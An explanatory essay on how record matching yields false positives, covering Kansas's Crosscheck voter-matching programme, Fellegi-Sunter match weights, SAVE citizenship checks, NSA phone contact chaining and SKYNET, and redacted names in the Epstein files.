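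Many Americans who move to another state never cancel their old voter registration. Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska launched Crosscheck, with about 9 million records, to find people who were registered or had voted in more than one state, according to KMAN (2013), a Kansas radio station. Kobach (2013), then the Kansas secretary of state and the programme's main champion, described the process to a presidential commission. Each January the member states uploaded their rolls to a shared server. Kansas compared the files and gave each state a list of its matches. Two records counted as a potential match if they had the same first name, last name and date of birth. The files also had fields for middle names and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, but neither had to match.

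In 2013, 22 states contributed 84.9 million records, and comparing them produced 5,033,206 potential matches. That total counts every pair twice, once in each state, so there were about 2.5 million pairs. According to Kobach's slides, Kansas had referred 14 double votes from the 2008 and 2010 elections for prosecution.

### How often chance produces a match

Suppose 1,000 different voters are called Michael Smith and their birth dates fall evenly over 60 years. There are about 21,900 possible dates, so any two of these men have about a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing one. But 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, so we would expect about 23 pairs (499,500 / 21,900) to have the same name and birth date, although nobody had registered twice. With 10,000 Michael Smiths, the expected number would be about 2,283.

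Real birth dates are uneven, which raises the number further. If p is the share of the group born on a given date, the expected number of matching pairs among n people is

n(n − 1)/2 × (the sum of p² over all dates)

and the sum is smallest when every date is equally common. For example, 20 people split evenly between two dates form 45 matching pairs on each, or 90 in all. If 15 of them have one date and 5 have the other, they form 105 + 10 = 115.

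People who share a first name have unevenly spread birth dates because names go in and out of fashion. If all 1,000 people with a name were born within the same 20 years, the expected number of matches would be 68 instead of 23. Some names are also more common among people born at certain times of year. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, found that American voters called June were often born in June, and those called Josefina were often born on 19 March, the name's feast day. If half of 1,000 women called June Smith were born in June, and their birth years covered the full 60 years, about 76 pairs would match.

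Placeholder birth dates add more false matches. Election officials sometimes enter the first of the month when they do not know a voter's birthday. Goel and colleagues found that 14% of the 2012 vote records they examined had a first-of-the-month birth date, about four times the expected share. Even if these records were spread evenly across the twelve months, they would raise the number of chance matches by about a third.

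### Estimating how many people voted twice

McDonald and Levitt (2008), in *Seeing Double Voting*, used this reasoning to study the 2004 election in New Jersey. According to Goel and colleagues, they found 884 pairs of vote records with the same name and date of birth, simulated how many pairs would occur by chance, and estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice. Their null model drew birth years from the ages of all voters, regardless of name, and treated all days of the year as equally likely. Both simplifications make the expected number of chance matches too low, so some chance matches are counted as double votes. When Goel and colleagues applied the same method to national data from 2012, they got an estimate of about 200,000 double votes. Their own method gave about a tenth of that, mainly because it accounted for names that are more common in some generations than in others.

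They started with a commercial file of 126 million votes cast in the 2012 presidential election. After removing records with first-of-the-month birthdays and seven states with unreliable dates, they had 104 million records, among which 763,133 pairs shared a first name, last name and date of birth. For each combination of name and birth year, they estimated the number of double voters as

k = (m − n(n − 1)/2 × S) / (1 − S)

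where n is the number of vote records, m is the number of pairs with the same birthday, and S is the probability that two different people with that name and birth year share a birthday. The numerator subtracts the expected chance matches from the observed ones. The denominator makes a small correction, because a double voter's two records match for certain and should not also count among the pairs that might match by chance.

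Suppose 100 votes came from Michael Smiths born in 1970, S is 0.003, and 16 pairs share a birthday. Chance accounts for 4,950 × 0.003 = 14.85 of those pairs, which leaves an estimate of about 1.15 double voters. The calculation estimates only the total and can't identify which pairs are double voters, and the estimate is reliable only when summed over a great many names.

The estimated total for the whole sample was 21,724 double votes, or 1 in 35 of the matching pairs. The other 97% were pairs of different people. Goel and colleagues had left out 19.3% of votes, and a double vote is visible only if both of its records remain, so they multiplied the estimate by 1.53 to cover all 129 million votes. This gave 33,346 double votes, or about 1 in 4,000 votes.

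That figure is an upper estimate because it assumes the file never records a vote for someone who did not vote. Charles Jeter, a state representative in North Carolina, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the poll book in South Carolina beside his old registration instead of her own.

Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 million voters in their sample had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of those second registrations as used, they would create about 21,000 false double votes, nearly all the double votes the researchers had estimated in the sample. To check whether that error rate was realistic, the researchers compared paper poll books with electronic records in 47 Philadelphia precincts. Of the registrations that the poll books showed as unused, 1% had an electronic record of a vote. If the same error rate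 applied nationwide, the estimated number of double votes would fall to about 10,000, or 1 for every 13,000 voters. One city cannot establish the national rate, so the true number of double votes in 2012 could be anywhere from almost none to about 33,000.

### What the flagged pairs turned out to be

Goel and colleagues also obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa in 2012. In 34,900 of them, both states had recorded the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Two different people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so matching digits almost always mean that the records belong to one person.

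| Which registration voted in 2012 | Same digits | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier registration date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About three quarters of these matches were therefore real double registrations. But at most 7 of the 34,900 pairs, or 0.02%, were double votes, and clerical errors could account for some of those. ACLU of Kansas (2019), a civil liberties group that sued over the programme, wrote that studies had found false positives more than 99% of the time. That figure is right if a match is taken to mean that somebody voted twice, but far too high if it is taken to mean only that somebody is registered twice.

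Pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote looked the most like fraud, but they were the least likely to belong to one person. Both registrations had been used in 17% of the pairs with different Social Security digits, but in only 0.03% of those with the same digits. Two votes are thus about 600 times as likely if the records belong to different people. The reason is that someone who has moved normally votes once, while two strangers vote independently. Among the 1,483 pairs with two votes, only about 1 in 200 had the same digits. The researchers' statistical model, which did not use Social Security numbers, had predicted 1 in 150.

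An Indiana rule required officials to cancel the earlier of two registrations that matched on name and birth date. In the Iowa data, 2,542 people had voted once, using the earlier registration, and 7 had apparently voted twice. Applied to these data, the rule would have cancelled 363 registrations used for a seemingly legitimate vote for every double vote it prevented. Goel and colleagues put the ratio at about 300, and the 2014 figures give 224. Some of these voters might have noticed the cancellation in time to register again.

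These ratios cover only pairs of registrations already known to belong to the same person. If officials had applied the rule to all 34,900 pairs, they would also have cancelled registrations belonging to strangers who shared a name and birthday, and the 2012 ratio would have been about 814 to 1. They usually could not have told strangers from true matches, because 65% of the pairs lacked the digits for at least one record. Iowa and its partner states may have had unusually few double votes, but even with ten times as many, the rule would have removed at least 36 legitimately used registrations for each double vote.

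Even a correct match does not show which registration is out of date. Someone might register in one state in 2012, move to another and vote there in 2014, then return and vote in the first state in 2016. If the first state revives the old registration, the voter's current registration has the earlier date.

### Match weights

Crosscheck treated every match on name and birth date the same. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter had published a more careful method decades earlier, in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and it is still the standard model for matching records.

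The method uses two probabilities for each field, such as last name: m, the probability that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees if they belong to different people. Misspellings and name changes keep m slightly below 1. Agreement adds a weight of log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person.

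Two thresholds then divide the pairs into three groups. The program links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person for review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on false links and false rejections, this procedure leaves the fewest pairs to review. (Language models can now make the same decision by reading the records, as a later section describes.)

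The value of u should depend on the name. Goel and colleagues counted 1,669,641 voters called Michael and 7,084 called Madeleine. In a file of about 100 million people, that is roughly 1 in 60 and 1 in 14,000. The weights below use invented but plausible figures for the other probabilities.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name Michael | 0.95 | 1 in 60 | 57 | 5.8 |
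| First name Madeleine | 0.95 | 1 in 14,000 | 13,300 | 13.7 |
| Last name Smith | 0.95 | 1 in 120 | 114 | 6.8 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1 in 21,900 | 21,243 | 14.4 |

Two Michael Smith records with the same birth date score 27.0, and two Madeleine Smith records score 34.9. The probability that either pair is one person also depends on the candidate pool. Suppose one state has 2 million voters, another has 4 million, and 40,000 people are on both rolls. The two rolls form 8 trillion pairs, so the odds that a random pair is one person are 1 to 200 million. The evidence for Michael Smith multiplies those odds by about 138 million, which gives a probability of 41%. The evidence for Madeleine Smith multiplies them by about 32 billion, which gives 99.4%.

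If the program links pairs with a match probability above 99% and rejects those below 1%, the thresholds are scores of about 34.2 and 21. It links the Madeleine Smiths and sends the Michael Smiths to a reviewer. The last four digits of their Social Security numbers would settle whether the Michael Smiths match. If m for the digits is 0.99, agreement adds 13.3 points and puts the pair well above the upper threshold, while disagreement subtracts 6.6 and puts it just below the lower one.

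Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, but first names are correlated with birth year. An even spread over 60 years would put about 118 of the 7,084 Madeleines in each year, but only 42 were born in 1970, so the name must be more common in other years. If most of them were born within the same 20 years, two different Madeleines would share a birth date three times as often as the table assumes. Madeleine Smith's score would then fall by 1.6 points to 33.3, and her pair would go to the reviewer too.

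### How Crosscheck ended

Kobach presented Crosscheck as a free way for states to meet their duty under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 to keep accurate rolls. The aim was reasonable, since most of the Iowa matches that researchers could check were real duplicates. The programme acknowledged in its guide for member states that a significant number of apparent double votes were false positives. According to Advancement Project (2017), a civil rights organisation, the guide attributed many of them to voters signing the wrong line or clerks scanning the wrong bar code.

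The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* complained that too few states took part in Crosscheck or a similar programme, the Electronic Registration Information Center, and that some member states ignored the reports they received. It quoted with approval an official's remark that one fraudulent vote is too many because it cancels a legal one. But wrongly cancelling a registration can also prevent a legal vote, and the Iowa figures suggest that Indiana's rule would have prevented far more legal votes than it protected.

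According to the public broadcaster WFYI (2019), Indiana defended its rule by pointing to the "confidence factors", such as Social Security number and date of birth, that officials used to judge a match. A federal appeals court kept the rule on hold in 2019. It held that Indiana had equated double registration with double voting, and that registering in another state is not a request for removal from Indiana's roll (Justia, *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson*, 2019). Indiana later replaced the law and left Crosscheck for its own system (Justia, *Common Cause Indiana v. Sullivan*, 2021).

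The programme stopped because of poor data security rather than poor matching. Florida officials had released the partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters in response to a public records request. Kansas had not run Crosscheck since 2017, when a Homeland Security audit found vulnerabilities, according to the Associated Press reporter Roxana Hegeman. In a settlement in December 2019, Kansas agreed not to restart it without new safeguards. Lowe (2019) reported in *Kansas Voter Tracking System Championed By Former SOS Kris Kobach Is ‘Dead’* that the ACLU's legal director in Kansas called the old system "dead".

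### Citizenship checks through SAVE

States now run a different kind of bulk check through SAVE, a federal system originally meant for checking the immigration status of benefit applicants. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's citizenship agency, USCIS, announced an overhaul that would let election officials check whether registered voters are citizens, according to the Institute for Responsive Government (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials had run about 60 million names by May 2026.

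SAVE flags very few people, but a substantial share of the flags are wrong. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports about 10,000 potential noncitizens among 49 million registrations, or 0.02%. A December 2026 Bipartisan Policy Center study, using detailed data from four jurisdictions, found that 22% of flagged people were US citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If the same share held for all 10,000 flags, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 2,200 citizens, or roughly 1 in 22,000 registrations.

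The two rates are easy to confuse. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters" as noncitizens. This must mean one in five of the people flagged, because if SAVE had misidentified a fifth of all voters, it would have flagged almost 10 million of the 49 million, and it flagged 10,000. USCIS also publishes an accuracy rate, which it recently lowered from 99% to 98%. That rate applies to the manual checks that follow a flag, so it does not conflict with the finding that 22% of flagged people were citizens.

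Crosscheck's false matches mostly came from treating two people as one. SAVE can identify the right person but still report the wrong citizenship status because its information is old. According to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, a lookup begins with Social Security data, which are not a reliable record of citizenship. If these data indicate that the voter was born abroad, SAVE checks immigration and State Department records. As of December 2025, however, it could not search Homeland Security files without an immigration number, which Social Security records often lack. Many results therefore depend on old Social Security data alone.

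USCIS's own account of its errors fits this explanation. The Washington Times lists two common cases: people born abroad as citizens who never obtained an official record of their citizenship, and child immigrants who became citizens automatically through a parent but did not update their files. For the second group, "not a citizen" was once true, and SAVE treats it as still true, which is a form of misbinding. Match weights cannot detect this error because every identifying field may agree. An official needs a current document from the voter, or at least the date of the citizenship record.

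A July 2026 Homeland Security report made another mistake when it claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most of them had only applied to register and were still in "pending" status, according to *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026). The report was wrong to call these applicants voters, even if SAVE was right about their citizenship.

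In September 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the use of the overhauled SAVE system, which a lower court had found to violate federal privacy protections (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a flag should send a voter's record to human review, without cancelling the registration. This works only if someone does the review, and a federal audit of SAVE's earlier use for benefits found that most agencies told to carry out further checks between 2012 and 2016 had not completed them (cited in Texas Civil Rights Project, 2026).

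## Searching phone records for terrorists: contact chains and SKYNET

A search for terrorists starts from a far lower base rate than a search for people registered to vote in two states. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has searched phone records for terrorists in two ways. Contact chaining follows calls outward from a suspect's number. SKYNET, an experiment from 2012, scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan on how closely their use resembled that of phones belonging to known al-Qaeda couriers.

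### Three hops from a suspect

US phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day under a programme that the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not its content or the callers' names.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2014), an independent federal agency, described how analysts searched these records. They began with a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of being associated with a terrorist organisation. The software returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (one hop away). The analyst could then see the contacts of those numbers (two hops) and the contacts of those contacts (three hops), but the software blocked anything further. The lender's agent works in much the same way when it goes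 from Daniel Marsh to his business contacts and then to theirs, but it has no limit on the number of hops.

PCLOB illustrated the growth by assuming that each number has 75 contacts not already in the chain. The third hop then adds 75³ numbers, or about 420,000. The table uses the same assumption and adds five hypothetical accomplices. The suspect calls three of them directly, reaches the fourth only through a go-between, and is three hops from the fifth.

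| Hops followed | Numbers added by the last hop | All numbers reached | Accomplices among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 5,625 | 5,700 | 4 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 421,875 | 427,575 | 5 | 0.001% |

The second hop is useful because it finds the man behind the go-between. But it also adds 5,624 other numbers, and each extra hop cuts the share of accomplices by a factor of nearly 60.

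The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. PCLOB calculated that, at 420,000 numbers per seed, their chains would contain over 120 million numbers. By then, a court had allowed the NSA to run three-hop searches automatically for every approved seed and keep the results in a separate store. Analysts could search that store for any number if they had a valid intelligence purpose, even if nobody suspected its owner of anything. They seem to have rarely looked at the third hop. According to PBS, a presidential review board found that they did so in "a very few instances". President Obama limited the programme to two hops in early 2014.

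The figure of 120 million is too high if the chains overlap, as they do when a suspect's friends also know each other. Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023), in *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, measured the reach of such searches in a month of real records from 1.4 million phone users. They started from a random 0.01% of the users, about 140 people. If every person in the chains added 75 new contacts, three hops would reach 59 million people, which is impossible in a network of that size. In the real records, two hops exposed 18.6% of all communication links, and three hops exposed 86.6%.

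### Numbers that strangers share

Some numbers have far more than 75 contacts. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler and a co-author, 2013) examined phone records from several hundred volunteers. Only one pair of volunteers had called each other, yet over 90% belonged to a single connected network because they had been in contact with the same outside numbers. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone connected 17.5% of them, and FedEx, Skype and telephone spammers connected many more. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but numbers that many people contact will link strangers in other phone records too.

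A phone number that many people call links its callers to each other, as Helen Price linked her clients, so a pizzeria with 2,000 customers puts about two million pairs of people two hops apart. T-Mobile had over 45 million subscribers, and if all of them called the same voicemail number, it linked about 10¹⁵ pairs.

Switchboards also create false links. If every call from an office shows the same number, all its employees appear in the records as one caller. When a clerk there rings a suspect, everyone the clerk's colleagues have ever called appears two hops from the suspect. Skype had the same effect because its users' outgoing calls came from a small set of shared numbers. This is the same error as merging two men called Marsh, but it merges many more people.

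NSA staff could remove "high volume" numbers before analysts searched the records. This helps, but many smaller hubs remain, such as clinics, taxi firms and schools. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports an estimate that two hops from one seed would still reach about 25,000 subscribers, even with national hubs removed and records kept for only 18 months. The presidential review board had assumed 100 contacts per number, which gives 10,000. Removing hubs can also lose a real link, for example if two plotters speak through a hotel switchboard. It is probably better to give a shared number less weight the more people call it, just as match weights count a shared "Madeleine" for more than a shared "Michael".

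Hubs also seem to have increased the number of records collected in the programme that replaced this one. Under the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the NSA no longer collected everyone's records and could go only two hops from a target. In 2018 it still received 434 million call records, and FCW, a trade publication, reported that these came from just 11 targets. PCLOB reported that the records contained more than 19 million different phone numbers, which is about 1.7 million per target. Reaching 1.7 million numbers in two hops without hubs would require each number to have about 1,300 contacts. The records included numbers that businesses use for marketing, and a few of these could account for much of the total, although a target may also have used several phones.

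### What the tips were worth

In an earlier programme, codenamed Stellar Wind, the NSA collected call and email data without warrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and passed tips to the FBI. The FBI measured how useful those tips had been. The Inspectors General of the agencies involved (2009) reviewed the programme in a secret report, parts of which the Obama administration later released.

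In 2004 the FBI general counsel's office examined a sample of the tips that agents had followed up. It counted a tip as a "significant contribution" if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or develop an informant. Only 1.2% of the tips from 2001 to 2004 qualified, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. (GantNews gives the same percentage but for tips from 2001 to 2005.) In 2006 the office reviewed every lead that the programme's wiretapping component had produced between August 2004 and January 2006, and found none useful.

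About 82 of every 83 tips in the first review contributed nothing significant. The method's precision was not necessarily 1.2%, because a tip can correctly identify a connection, such as a suspect's sister, and still be of no use. The figure also covers the whole programme, including its email data, so it does not measure contact chaining alone.

One useful tip in 83 might still be worth having if each check is quick and harmless, given the harm a missed plotter could do. FBI officials continued to call the programme useful. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, told the inspectors general that it had helped show that terrorist cells were not embedded in the United States to the extent officials had feared, as quoted by the blog emptywheel. That is a real benefit only if the search would probably have found such cells had they existed. The FBI's two reviews counted useful tips but did not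 measure how many plotters the programme missed. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the inspectors general that it is very hard to measure a programme's effectiveness without "tagging" its leads so that someone can later see what part each one played.

PCLOB applied a stricter test to the successor programme, asking whether the FBI had learned anything it did not already know. In 2020, it reported that the programme had cost over $100 million in three years and that its records had contributed to only 15 intelligence reports, just two of which had given the FBI unique information. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, the FBI vetted a person named in one of the two and decided that no further action was warranted. The other concerned a phone number that US authorities already knew about, and it led to a foreign intelligence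 investigation. That is about $50 million for each report with new information, and $100 million for the one investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 after repeated errors in the data.

False positives only partly explain this poor return, some of which PCLOB attributed to changes in technology since the first version of the programme. Two of its members argued that following several hops can "add significant intelligence value" to an investigation. They may well be right when investigators have other evidence to narrow the chain, as investigators did when they traced the September 11 hijackers' contacts after the attacks. Without such evidence, most of the people in a chain are irrelevant to the investigation.

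### How SKYNET scored phones

Al-Qaeda's leaders used couriers, and the CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of them, partly through calling patterns. A courier who never calls a known suspect will not appear in a contact chain. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides that Snowden leaked, describes a four-step attempt to find such people by their behaviour.

1. Choose the phones. The analysts took every "selector" seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. A selector is an identifier such as a phone number or a SIM card's code.
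2. Measure their use. For each one they calculated 80 features from the phone network's records, including how many different cell sites it used and how many calls it received a day.
3. Train a program on phones that known couriers had used and on ordinary ones.
4. Score all 55 million and examine those at the top.

The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, found more of the patterns in another NSA presentation from 2012. They included trips from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back, overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls. Each has innocent explanations. A lorry driver makes overnight trips, and someone short of phone credit may only take calls. SKYNET relied on the combination being rarer than any single pattern.

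The analysts had seven known examples of courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. Their first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. It looked promising in early experiments but did much worse when they compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in the region. At a setting that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones. A version that used only outgoing activity wrongly flagged 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

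A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into a score, did much better. Each tree sorts phones by a series of questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of cell sites. The analysts trained the forest on six couriers and on ordinary phones from a random sample of 100,000, then tested whether it could find the seventh courier. They repeated this, leaving out each courier in turn. At a 50% miss rate, the false alarm rate was 0.18%.

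The analysts then added training examples by searching the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracting the phone numbers, and keeping only mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%. But a number can appear in a report about couriers without belonging to one, so some of the new examples were based on co-occurrence. And because the analysts had picked these examples partly for their travel, the program was bound to learn that unusual travel is typical of couriers, whether or not that is true.

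### From percentages to people

The slides' false alarm rate is what earlier sections call a false positive rate, so the percentages apply to all the phones that don't belong to couriers, which is nearly all 55 million. The number of real couriers is unknown, so the table shows the precision for 100 couriers and for 1,000, assuming that half are missed in every case.

| Method | False alarm rate | Ordinary phones flagged | Precision with 100 couriers | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
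|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Random forest with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

If some owners had several SIM cards, there would be somewhat fewer people than phones. Either way, the best version would have flagged thousands of people who were not couriers, and by Bayes' rule at least nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong.

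These rates are uncertain. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008% is only eight phones. Another random sample could easily give four or fifteen, which would mean between about 2,000 and 8,000 false alarms in the whole population. The miss rate is even less certain because it depends on seven examples. A method that finds four of seven couriers could plausibly have a true recall from about 20% to 90%. Adding the extra examples also slightly worsened the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how close to the top of the list the known couriers came. It fell from about 1/10 to 1/14.

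The analysts were also optimistic because the ranking clearly wasn't random. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had them under surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. The top 100 included 6 tasked phones, 46 times the 0.13 expected by chance.

But a tasked phone does not necessarily belong to a courier. If 0.64 tasked phones are expected in every 500, then about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were under surveillance, for all kinds of reasons. According to The Intercept, the top hits included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The result therefore shows that SKYNET gave high scores to the sort of people the NSA was already watching. Some of the phones that the analysts had added from intelligence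 reports may also have been under surveillance. If those phones stayed in the ranking, the result counted some of the program's own training examples as successes.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an employee of Al Jazeera.

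Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, written a book about him and received his taped messages for broadcast. In an August 2010 letter found after his death, bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions, as a source would when dealing with a reporter. The presentation contains no evidence for its claim that Zaidan was a member, and the NSA declined to explain it.

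Zaidan was already under suspicion when SKYNET scored him. The slide gives his number on a US terrorist watch list, so the government apparently had a file on him. A journalist who covers al-Qaeda travels to the same cities as its couriers and speaks to some of the same people. If Zaidan's phone records would look much the same whether he was a courier or a journalist, the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1, and the score should hardly change anyone's mind about which he is. But an analyst who saw that a man on the watch list also moved like a courier might have taken the score as confirmation of the file.

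The program could not have learned this difference from the seven couriers and 100,000 random phones. Perhaps a few dozen people in Pakistan did work like Zaidan's, and a random sample of one phone in 550 would probably include none of them. The false alarm rate therefore describes ordinary Pakistanis, and it could be far higher among journalists, aid workers and others who travel to conflict areas.

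### The dispute over the slides

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a critique whose headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports Ball's objections that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the NSA's accuracy estimate was worthless if it had used the same records for both. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) put the possible number of mislabelled people at 99,000.

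The first objection is right. The second is only partly right, because the analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing the program on that courier, but the slides don't show that they did the same for the ordinary phones. If the forest had been trained on a phone labelled as ordinary, it would be unlikely to flag that phone later, and the false alarm rate for new phones would be higher than 0.18%. Leaving out one courier at a time is also a weak test if the seven knew each other or worked in the same way. It can show that the program detects another member of the same group, but couriers for a different group may behave differently.

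The figure of 99,000 is correctly calculated from the 0.18% rate, and the lower rate in the same slides gives 4,400. Neither figure is the number of people the NSA treated as terrorists, because that depends on where the agency set the threshold and what it did with the results.

According to Gerwitz's blog post *Bureaucratic Agency* (2016), Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that sifting a large dataset for candidates in this way is normal, that the candidates were leads rather than likely targets, and that the slides presented an experiment not yet in operation. The slides support much of this, since they describe the findings as preliminary and mention no strikes. Popular Science puts the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the United States clearly did not attack everyone who would be on a list of 99,000.

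The reply leaves open how much weight the people who chose targets gave to a score. Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets by itself, and more likely that analysts and commanders used such results as one source among several. But it warns that they might come to rely on phone data where they had few sources on the ground. It also points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because that depends largely on what the person has done. So even a correct match with courier-like behaviour would not establish that someone was a lawful target.

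### When people check every lead

A ranking with low precision can still help analysts decide whom to look at first. If they have time to examine 100 phones, a hundred with 46 times the usual number of surveillance targets is better than a random hundred. At one working day per phone, however, one analyst would need about 450 years to check 99,000 false alarms and 20 years to check 4,400. The top 500 phones would take a little over two years, but nobody knows how many couriers were among them.

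Checking the flagged phones improves precision only if the check can distinguish couriers from everyone else, and only to that extent. Suppose the best version flags the phones of 4,400 innocent people and 50 couriers. A check that clears 99% of the innocent people and keeps 90% of the couriers leaves 44 innocent people and 45 couriers. That might justify investigating all 89 more closely, though this would be intrusive for the 44, but it could not justify detaining or killing any of them, because each would be about as likely to be innocent as not.

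The check also has to use evidence that didn't go into the score. An analyst who sees trips between Peshawar and Lahore on a flagged phone's map has learned nothing new, because those trips helped produce the score. It is more useful to ask what the owner does for a living, who can confirm it, and whether that work explains the pattern. Zaidan's slide already listed his occupation, directly under the claim that he belonged to al-Qaeda, so the label stayed even after someone had looked up who he was.

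Analysts also need to record what first drew attention to each person, as Mueller's remark about tagging implies. If they put the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance and later run the same test, all 500 will count as tasked, and SKYNET will appear to have a perfect record even if it has found no couriers.

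## People named in the same documents: the Epstein files

Two people can be named in the same document without ever having been in contact, whereas a phone record at least shows that one number called another. A large archive contains many such pairs of names. The best-known recent example is the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking.

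Congress ordered the release of the Epstein files in the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law on 19 November 2025. After smaller releases in December, the Department of Justice published more than 3 million pages on 30 January 2026. This brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages, along with some 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. The files came from the cases against Epstein and his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell, several FBI investigations and inquiries into Epstein's death. The department chose to collect too much rather than too little, so a name can appear in the files for many reasons.

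| Kind of record | Why a name can appear in it |
|---|---|
| Emails | The person wrote to Epstein, or other people mentioned them |
| Contact lists | Epstein or his staff noted a number, whether or not anyone rang it |
| Flight logs | The person was a passenger or a member of the crew |
| Press cuttings | Someone forwarded an article that mentioned the person |
| Tips from the public | A stranger accused the person, truthfully or not |
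| Case papers | The person was a victim, witness, lawyer, investigator or suspect |
| Photo line-ups | The police needed another face to put beside a suspect's |

The department released everything responsive that the public had sent to the FBI, and warned that some of it might be fake.

### Six names read aloud in Congress

On Monday 9 February 2026, the Act's two main sponsors, Democrat Ro Khanna and Republican Thomas Massie, went to a government office to read less-redacted versions of the files. They could not bring in devices and could take out only written notes, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. After about two hours, Massie told reporters that at least six men whose names the department had blacked out were "likely incriminated by their inclusion in these files" (Rev, *Massie and Khanna on Epstein Files*, transcript). The two did not specify what the men were supposed to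 have done, according to Axios' *Epstein file review yields 6 new "likely incriminated" men, lawmakers say* (2026).

For four of the six, the evidence was one document. Massie described it as a list of 20 people that showed Epstein's and Maxwell's names and hid almost all the others. The Act allowed redactions mainly to protect victims, so a man's hidden name looked like a favour to a powerful friend, but it could also have been a mistake. More than 500 people had reviewed the files, and if they had wrongly hidden a name on one page in 10,000, about 350 pages would contain that error.

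Massie suggested the right explanation that same Monday, writing that the men might be "just randoms in a line-up", according to Raw Story's *GOP rebel corners top Trump official on Epstein files blunder*, an article on a partisan site. Late that evening the department revealed the names. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, announced that it had "unredacted all non-victim names" from a document Massie had cited, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). Massie later complained that the department had released the names without the context he had offered.

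On Tuesday Khanna read all six names aloud in the House of Representatives. In the official text, *Decoding Epstein Files* (2026), he called them "wealthy, powerful men" whom the department had hidden for no apparent reason, and argued that if two hours had turned up six, the 3 million files must conceal many more. According to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*, the documents did not appear to directly implicate any of the six in a crime, and Khanna did not allege a specific crime.

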